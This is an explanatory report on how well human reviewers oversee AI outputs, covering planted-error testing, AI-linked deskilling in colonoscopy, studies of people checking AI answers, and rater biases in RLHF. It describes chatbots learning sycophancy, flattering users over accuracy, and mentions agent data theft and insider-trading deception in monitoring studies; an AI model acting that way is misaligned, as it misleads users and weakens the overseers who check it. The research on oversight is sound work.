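Test sets like PERFORMS contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known answers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half the cases in a session had cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers. Newly trained airport officers also missed more targets when targets were rare.

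Some of these misses are motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simple search task when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reported that it persisted in their baggage-like task, and that it came mostly from a higher threshold for reporting a target, with little due to lower skill.

A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rare faults. Suppose a missed fault does 6.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, the weight that radiologists gave to missed pneumonia. If p is the share of faulty items, a reviewer does the least harm by flagging an item whenever the evidence is at least

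(1 − p) / (6.7 × p)

times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. That is 1.3 times when 10% of items are faulty, and 14.8 times when 1% are. On the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 should then catch 77% of the faults in the first case and only 28% in the second.

Reviewers of an AI that is usually right rarely see a fault, and this reviewer misses a larger share of faults when they are rare. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of faults per 1,000 outputs falls from 100 to 10, but the number this reviewer misses falls only from 23 to 7. A team that tested the reviewer on a set where half the items were faulty would greatly overestimate how many faults the reviewer catches in daily work. Planted test cases should therefore be rare too, which makes it slow to collect enough of them.

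### What twenty planted cases can show

Suppose a team plants 20 faulty items and passes anyone who catches at least 17. For a reviewer whose true detection rate is d, the chance of catching exactly k is

P(k) = C(20, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. The chance of passing is P(17) + P(18) + P(19) + P(20). For a reviewer who detects 90% of faults, that is 19.0% + 28.5% + 27.0% + 12.2%, or about 87%, so a good reviewer fails 13% of the time. A reviewer who detects only 70% passes 11% of the time.

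These error rates are worse than they look, because most reviewers are probably competent. Suppose that in a group of 100 reviewers, 90 detect 90% of faults and 10 detect 70%. About 12 of the good reviewers and 9 of the weak ones will fail the test, so more than half of those who fail are good reviewers. If the team repeats the test every three months, a good reviewer has a 43% chance of failing at least once in a year.

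If everyone who fails takes a second set of 20 cases, a good reviewer's chance of failing falls to 1.8%, but a weak reviewer's chance of passing rises to 20%. Reducing both errors requires a test with more cases.

| Planted cases | Pass mark | Reviewer who detects 90% fails | Reviewer who detects 70% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 50 | 41 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 81 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

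A reviewer who handles 100 items a day, one of them planted, needs four working weeks to see 20 planted cases and twenty weeks to see 100. The team also has to check false alarms on sound items.

### Charts that reveal a gradual decline

Pooling results across reviewers gives an answer about the team much sooner. Suppose ten reviewers each get two planted cases a day, or 100 a week in total, and normally catch 80%. A control chart plots the weekly detection rate between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross:

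limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Here p is the usual detection rate and n is the number of planted cases per week, so the limits are 68% and 92%. A drop to 50% would show up at once. But if the true rate slipped to 75%, it would take about five months on average for a weekly rate to fall below 68%.

A cumulative sum chart finds small declines faster because it adds up shortfalls across weeks. The team picks a reference value halfway between the usual rate and the decline it wants to catch, here 77.5%. Each week it adds 77.5 minus that week's detection rate to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the weekly rates are 79, 74, 76, 73, 75 and 72. The running total is then 0, 3.5, 5, 9.5, 12 and 17.5. With an alarm limit of 16, the alarm is triggered in week six, although no single week came near 68%. On average, the chart would detect the decline to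 75% in about seven weeks, with a false alarm roughly once in fifteen years.

The same records can show when people err. Over twelve weeks the team collects 1,200 planted cases, or 300 for each quarter of a shift, which is enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between two quarters. One reviewer would have only 30 cases per quarter, far too few. The software should choose the time of each planted case at random, so that hard cases don't pile up in busy hours, and record how many items the reviewer has already handled that day. To study tenure, the team should follow the same people over time. Comparing newcomers with veterans can mislead, because weak reviewers may have left.

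### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked whether doctors who regularly use AI to spot these growths become worse at finding them without it.

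Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment switched the AI on automatically on some days and left it off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

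Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so these percentages don't measure the share of cases the doctors caught, as a test with planted cases would. If the later patients were healthier, the figure would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. The later patients differed somewhat in age and sex. More importantly, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from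 795 to 1,382, so the mix of patients and the doctors' workload may have changed.

The results with AI raise the same doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved earlier without it. Either exposure to AI had made them worse even with its help, or something else about the later period lowered the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have lost skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had previously used AI. Zhou also notes that the Budzyń study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

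The decline also varied between centres. Based on the study's counts, adenoma detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, but by only 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. More skilled doctors may have more to lose, but a rate that was high by chance in the autumn would also fall without any loss of skill.

### Later studies of the same question

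A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the two periods without AI.

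The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The conditions also differed, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

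*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, used cumulative sums to follow doctors for three years at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI. Adenoma detection in procedures without AI did not decline. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It proposes that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But the study did not randomise patients, and advanced cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the two groups may have differed in how ill they were.

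A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), found that adenoma detection rose by 4.2 points at veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere. It left the question of lost skill open. The Polish researchers call their own study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters from other doctors, which seems right. Loss of skill is plausible enough to monitor, but nobody has shown that AI caused it.

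### Planted errors in AI output

Two studies from 2026 planted errors in the kind of work that AI reviewers do. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

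The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were about right, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, and noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%). They had already watched and rated every video, and more than a quarter of the scores they saw were altered. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first and rarely meet an error might well do worse.

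In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded defect that passed the automatic checks. One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

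Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests were often unrelated to what could go wrong. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't notice. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where the defect remained, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed it. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

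### Choosing reviewers by tested ability

Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so the reviewer's skill matters. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) also supports testing people before giving them the job. It compared people's judgements of how similar faces look with those of facial-recognition algorithms. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and those with the highest scores agreed most with the algorithms. Dobolyi concludes that an organisation needs to measure how good a reviewer is at the task, as it would for an AI model.

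That advice is sound, but high scorers who compare faces much as the algorithm does may get the same pairs wrong. An organisation should select reviewers with a test that has known answers and includes pairs the algorithm gets wrong.

### Whether the planted answers can be trusted

Someone has to confirm that each planted error is an error. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because finding the error took outside knowledge. A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, so experts could be marked wrong for disagreeing with the AI. The results hardly changed when the researchers used the experts' unaided ratings as the reference instead. But experts can also share an error. All 12 accepted a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, although the AI detected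 the mistake.

The safest planted fault is a change to a verified item that anyone can check, such as a wrong figure in a summary whose source gives the right one. Two people should confirm the fault independently, without seeing any AI verdict. Reviewers should also be able to appeal, and if one shows that a planted "fault" was acceptable, the team should drop the item from everyone's score.

Staff may also recognise the tests. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues about suspecting "a trap" after a failed task and checking more carefully in the second round. If reviewers recognise 30% of the planted cases and catch all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest, their measured detection rate will be 72%. A team can check for this by comparing detection rates on new and reused planted cases, or by asking reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests.

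The hardest problem is whether planted errors resemble real ones. In the programming study, participants caught 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of about 42%, but if nine out of ten real faults were of the harder kind, people would catch only about 15% of real faults. Teams should copy real faults found through incidents or random rechecks, and report results separately for each kind. They can then check, as the PERFORMS researchers did, whether people who do badly on planted cases also miss more faults in their ordinary work.

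### Feedback, rest, retraining and practice without AI

Feedback is the easiest correction to combine with planted cases. Halfway through their tasks, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they recognised more of the defects their checks exposed. Their confidence barely changed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice or suspicion may explain some of the increase in fixes.

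The effect of a warning may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence for spreading planted cases through the week instead of testing once a year. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people find more rare targets afterwards. A review team could begin each shift with such a burst if it also watched for extra false alarms.

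The evidence that rest breaks help is weaker than one might expect. European rules normally limit airport officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. But in a study of more than a million mammograms in England (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016), cancer detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch. Changing the order of cases so that two readers would not both see the same case when tired made no difference. An AI review team should check how its own results vary by hour before it adds more breaks.

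Retraining should target the specific error that readers make. In October 2021 the PERFORMS scheme offered a special set of cases to help readers who recalled too many healthy women. Among the 317 readers who also took the regular tests before and after it, recall rates fell significantly. There was no comparison group, so the fall may have had another cause. Readers may also have raised their threshold for recall, so such a programme has to check that they do not miss more cancers.

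In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly switch the AI off to practice skills it might erode, and that their performance with and without it be audited separately. They argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put the attention they save to good use elsewhere, and that this becomes dangerous only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI fails. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether practicing without AI works.

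A team whose reviewers use an AI assistant to find faults could test this directly. For three months, it could give a random half of the reviewers the assistant on 80% of their items and the other half on 20%, then test everyone without it on the same planted cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 74%, the team would need about 770 verdicts on planted cases from each half, and more if reviewers differ widely in skill. Both halves would work during the same months and from the same queue, so a change in the mix of cases could not be mistaken for a loss of skill, as it could have been in Poland.

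## People checking the answers and actions of AI models

An AI's answer can help a reviewer when it is right and mislead the reviewer when it is wrong. A single accuracy figure combines the two effects, so a team can adopt an AI assistant, see accuracy hold steady, and not notice that its reviewers now catch fewer of the AI's errors. Measuring the effects separately requires knowing which of the AI's answers were wrong, so researchers have given people questions with known answers.

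### Accuracy on the AI's right and wrong answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions or reasoning puzzles. For others, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Nine people answered each item, three without help and three in each of two conditions with AI help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as that committee's answer. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, also answered the items. The researchers chose tasks that a model got right less than 70% of the time, so the models' scores are low by design.

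Let a be the share of items that the AI gets right. Two further quantities describe the people: q₁ is their accuracy on the items the AI gets right, and q₀ is their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Then

overall human accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

The table applies this to Sonnet, with the study's percentages converted to counts per 1,000 items.

| | Right when the AI is right (653 items) | Right when the AI is wrong (347 items) | Right overall |
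|---|---|---|---|
| Committees without help | 498 (76%) | 127 (37%) | 625 |
| Committees shown Sonnet's suggested answers | 546 (84%) | 71 (21%) | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But q₀, the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, or 56 fewer corrections per 1,000 items. An organisation that already has the AI's answers can gain from human checking only when people correct the AI's errors.

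To measure the influence of an AI's advice, a team has to compare q₀ with and without that advice. The gap between q₁ and q₀ does not measure automation bias, because items that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Committees that had never seen Sonnet's answers were right on 76% of the items Sonnet got right and only 37% of those it got wrong.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. Unassisted committees were right on another 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 78.0%. Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5%.

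People were useful partners because their mistakes differed from the models'. Sonnet's correctness correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's but only at 0.41 with the committees'. On seven of the eight datasets, committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. In one set of household tasks, committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. When judging reports from a simulated trading agent, people cleared 31 honest ones that Sonnet had called deceptive, and Sonnet caught four deceptive ones that people missed.

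### Two forms of help

The first form of help, called Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, in the hope that raters would recognise a better alternative when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, but they rarely did. When the first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on deception items and 16% of the time on items about which of two replies a user had preferred.

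In one deception item, a trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips and then tells its manager that it considered the tips. According to the answer key, the message is not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Three other raters, who were shown a reason for each answer, all chose "deceptive", but they reported less confidence than the unassisted raters.

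The second form, iterative subtask delegation, was meant to leave the uncertain parts of a task to people. Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. But Gemini was confident about nearly all its answers. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to answer, so raters were again mostly reviewing the AI's answers.

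With this help, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A team looking only at overall accuracy would have called the help an improvement.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. Top-N lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, perhaps because the assistant could not search the web, while some unassisted raters may have. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and to 84.9% with subtask delegation.

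### Rules for choosing between human and AI answers

If people and AI make different mistakes, a rule could decide for each item whose answer to use. Its gain over the AI alone is

(share of items where it picks the human and only the human is right) − (share where it picks the human and only the AI is right)

Shi and colleagues tested rules that pick the human or the AI, whichever is more confident, rules that pick the human when the AI's confidence falls below a cutoff, and rules that use both confidence scores to predict who is right. They tested them on 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence measure. The best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, still averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI, whichever was better. The rules did slightly better when all test items were pooled. The best rule for Sonnet and unassisted committees reached 68.0%, compared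 with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for perfect selection.

The rules gained so little because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for committees, whose confidence was measured by how far the three raters agreed.

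Sonnet was also often wrong without any sign of doubt. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, it gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. All three people gave the right answer, but the rule settled ties in the AI's favour, so Sonnet's answer won. In another case, a rule fitted to Gemini's confidence chose Gemini's answer on every item, so the human answers had no effect.

### Separate groups and imperfect answer keys

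Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups of raters may have differed. On the robot tasks, just 11 people supplied all the unassisted answers. The two forms of help also used different models, Sonnet for Top-N and Gemini for subtask delegation, so the study can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the model. Still, a less able group of raters would probably do worse on every kind of item. Both assisted groups instead did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if the AI's answers influenced them.

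The answer keys are also doubtful, because the researchers required them to be only 90% accurate. Random errors in the keys for yes/no items would have little effect. If a tenth of those keys were wrong, the measured 12.7% of items where only people were right would correspond to a true figure of about 12.4%. But a capable AI will disagree with the key most often where the key is wrong. Sonnet disagreed with the key on 34.7% of items. In the worst case, with a tenth of all keys wrong and Sonnet right on all of those items, 29% of its apparent errors would be errors in the key. People who agreed with the key on those items would be credited with correcting Sonnet when they were actually wrong.

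The researchers found an item of this kind, in which the answer key marked assisted raters wrong for calling an agent's behaviour suspicious, as the AI had. The transcript did contain the data theft the AI had described, but the key apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. An overseer can therefore be unfairly marked wrong for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing with it.

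Two data-handling mistakes would have changed the results if the researchers hadn't corrected them before the final analysis. Older ratings were mistakenly included in the unassisted condition, which gave some factual questions about seven votes instead of three. Larger committees are more accurate, so the AI's help looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, a program that read the answers discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings but less than 0.1% of those from subtask delegation, because only the assisted screens forced people to use the expected format.

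### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people catch more errors when they have time to look things up. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants stated how likely each of two answers was to be right. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their probabilities again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

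Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Many participants found nothing against the AI's answer and took that as evidence for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

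That reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose a person gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose four in ten wrong answers without ever discrediting a right one. If the research turns up nothing, confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%. But among wrong answers, confidence would fall to zero for four in ten and rise to 83% for the other six, so the average would drop from 75% to 50%. Good research should therefore lower average confidence in wrong answers, but in this experiment that average rose.

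Bias may not be the only cause. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and web pages on those topics may have encouraged the same mistakes. The experiment also didn't randomly assign anyone to do the research without seeing the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes ten additional people who worked without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the main participants. But two of the ten scored higher than all 106 main participants and two scored lower than almost all of them, so the average of such a small group is weak evidence of the typical effect.

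Half of the main participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research. The list didn't help. Those who received it got 73% of the answers right, and the others got 74%. For the items GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the results, they found that on the factual questions, participants had sent fewer messages before right answers (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none.

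This fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest, the pair scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, even if the person never spots a flaw in the model's reasoning. The pair loses its advantage over the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, since easy questions also need less discussion. On a reading task, where people had too little time to find the answers themselves, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

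In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an older model, GPT-3.5, about similar questions. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, less than the model's 75%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

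### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

A natural remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that the instructions described as 96% accurate. The researchers had set the advice themselves, so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound waves also came from a different recording than the sound.

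The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the 58% directly measures q₀. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline.

A random half of the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. This did not help. In the last block, these physicians were right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so there is little evidence that judging first did harm.

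The accuracy of the physicians' first judgements did not change significantly as the AI got worse, and from the second block on, it was higher than the accuracy of their final answers. The physicians had gathered the right information but then abandoned some of their correct judgements. They also became less confident in their first judgements, although the accuracy of those judgements had not fallen significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the physicians doubted themselves more than the AI.

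In practice, an AI may fail more gradually or only on some patients, and physicians would have other information besides a recording. The blocks also always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. But a study of mammograms found a similar effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The effect was smaller for very experienced radiologists, who rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

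Writing down a first judgement is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a failing AI even if the reviewers don't notice. Suppose physicians working alone are right on 80% of recordings, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings when it is 90% accurate, 44% when it is 60% accurate, and 80% when it is always wrong. A hospital that pooled many physicians' first judgements could see disagreement rise while each physician still assumed the mistakes were their own. The rise wouldn't prove that the AI had become less accurate, since harder cases or less careful physicians could also cause it, but it would be a good reason to check a sample against an outside standard.

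### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to show reviewers the evidence an AI found but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. A fact-checking AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted raters.

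The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same verdict. People did better than the AI on low-confidence sentences. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same data.

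This kind of routing also hides the AI's confident mistakes from reviewers. The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences sent to people. Even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups different parts of the AI's output. For the 280 uncertain sentences, the most useful version showed only search results and selected quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this group was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the group was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences it judged correctly, but did significantly worse than people without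 help on those it got wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

In a further round, combining the AI with majority votes of people who saw the evidence reached 91.3% accuracy. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of that gain. By the last round, unassisted individuals' average accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate.

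Showing evidence without a verdict is therefore the most promising of these forms of help, but its support comes from one fact-checking task. A team would need to test it again as its reviewers improve, and it may work less well when the evidence is the AI's own account of what it did.

### What to record about each judgement

As with forecasts, an AI review team should save each reviewer's judgement before and after the AI's verdict appears, along with exactly what the reviewer saw. If the team can also determine independently whether the AI was right, at least for a random sample, it can build a table like this one, which uses invented numbers.

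| | First judgement right | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 items) | 720 | 810 |
| AI wrong (100 items) | 60 | 40 |
| All items | 780 | 850 |

The AI's advice raised reviewers' accuracy from 78% to 85%, but they now catch 40 of the AI's errors instead of 60. If reviewers are giving yes/no verdicts on whether the AI's output is sound, the advice prevents 90 false alarms but causes them to miss 20 more errors. The advice is beneficial overall only if a missed error does less than 4.5 times the harm of a false alarm.

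Reviewers who know they will get AI advice may take less care over their first judgements, so these may differ from the judgements of someone working alone. The team should therefore randomly assign items to come with no AI advice, with evidence only, or with a verdict. Each version should get the same number of votes per item, and the team should log every answer it discards.

A team needs about 120 AI errors under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in q₀ like the one with Top-N, from 37% to 21%. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, that means checking about 1,200 items per version. Planting errors would reduce the number of items needed, if the planted errors resemble real ones.

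If the answer key later looks doubtful, the team should recheck a random sample of all items as well as the items where the AI's answer differs from the key. Rechecking only the differences would fix the items where the AI was wrongly marked incorrect, but would miss the errors that the AI and the key share.

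## Raters whose preferences train and rank chatbots

When two chatbots each draft a condolence letter, no answer key can settle which is better, so developers ask people to choose. These choices help train chatbots and rank them. If the raters share a bias toward long, confident or flattering answers, chatbots learn to give such answers, and those that do rank higher.

### From pairwise choices to a score

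The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a response that wins 60 of 100 comparisons leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The analyst looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

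A ranking gives each chatbot one score. In the training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict a score from the text of the prompt and the response. It can then rate responses that no person has seen, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

Suppose a user states a false belief. One response corrects it, and another agrees and compliments the user. If the tone were the same, raters would favor the correction by 0.4 in log-odds, but they also enjoy flattery, which adds 0.7 to the other response. The flattering response therefore leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the wrong answer higher.

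Collecting more choices from raters doesn't remove their shared taste for flattery, or any other bias they share, whereas random mistakes would only move the scores closer together. If half the raters liked flattery and the other half disliked it equally, the flattering response would win only 41% of the time.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised description of training, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose the chatbot flattered the user 20% of the time before training, and flattering responses score 0.3 higher than others. With β = 10, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e³, from 1:4 to about 5:1, so the chatbot flatters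 83% of the time. Showing the user the highest-scoring of eight responses from the original chatbot would have the same effect, because the chance that at least one of them is flattering is 1 − 0.8⁸, also 83%.

### Experiments on flattery and overlooked errors

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found it in all five leading assistants they tested, and found that human preference data tended to favour responses that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Shapira and colleagues report that this preference for agreement remained when Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

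Raters can also overlook errors that have nothing to do with their own opinions. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

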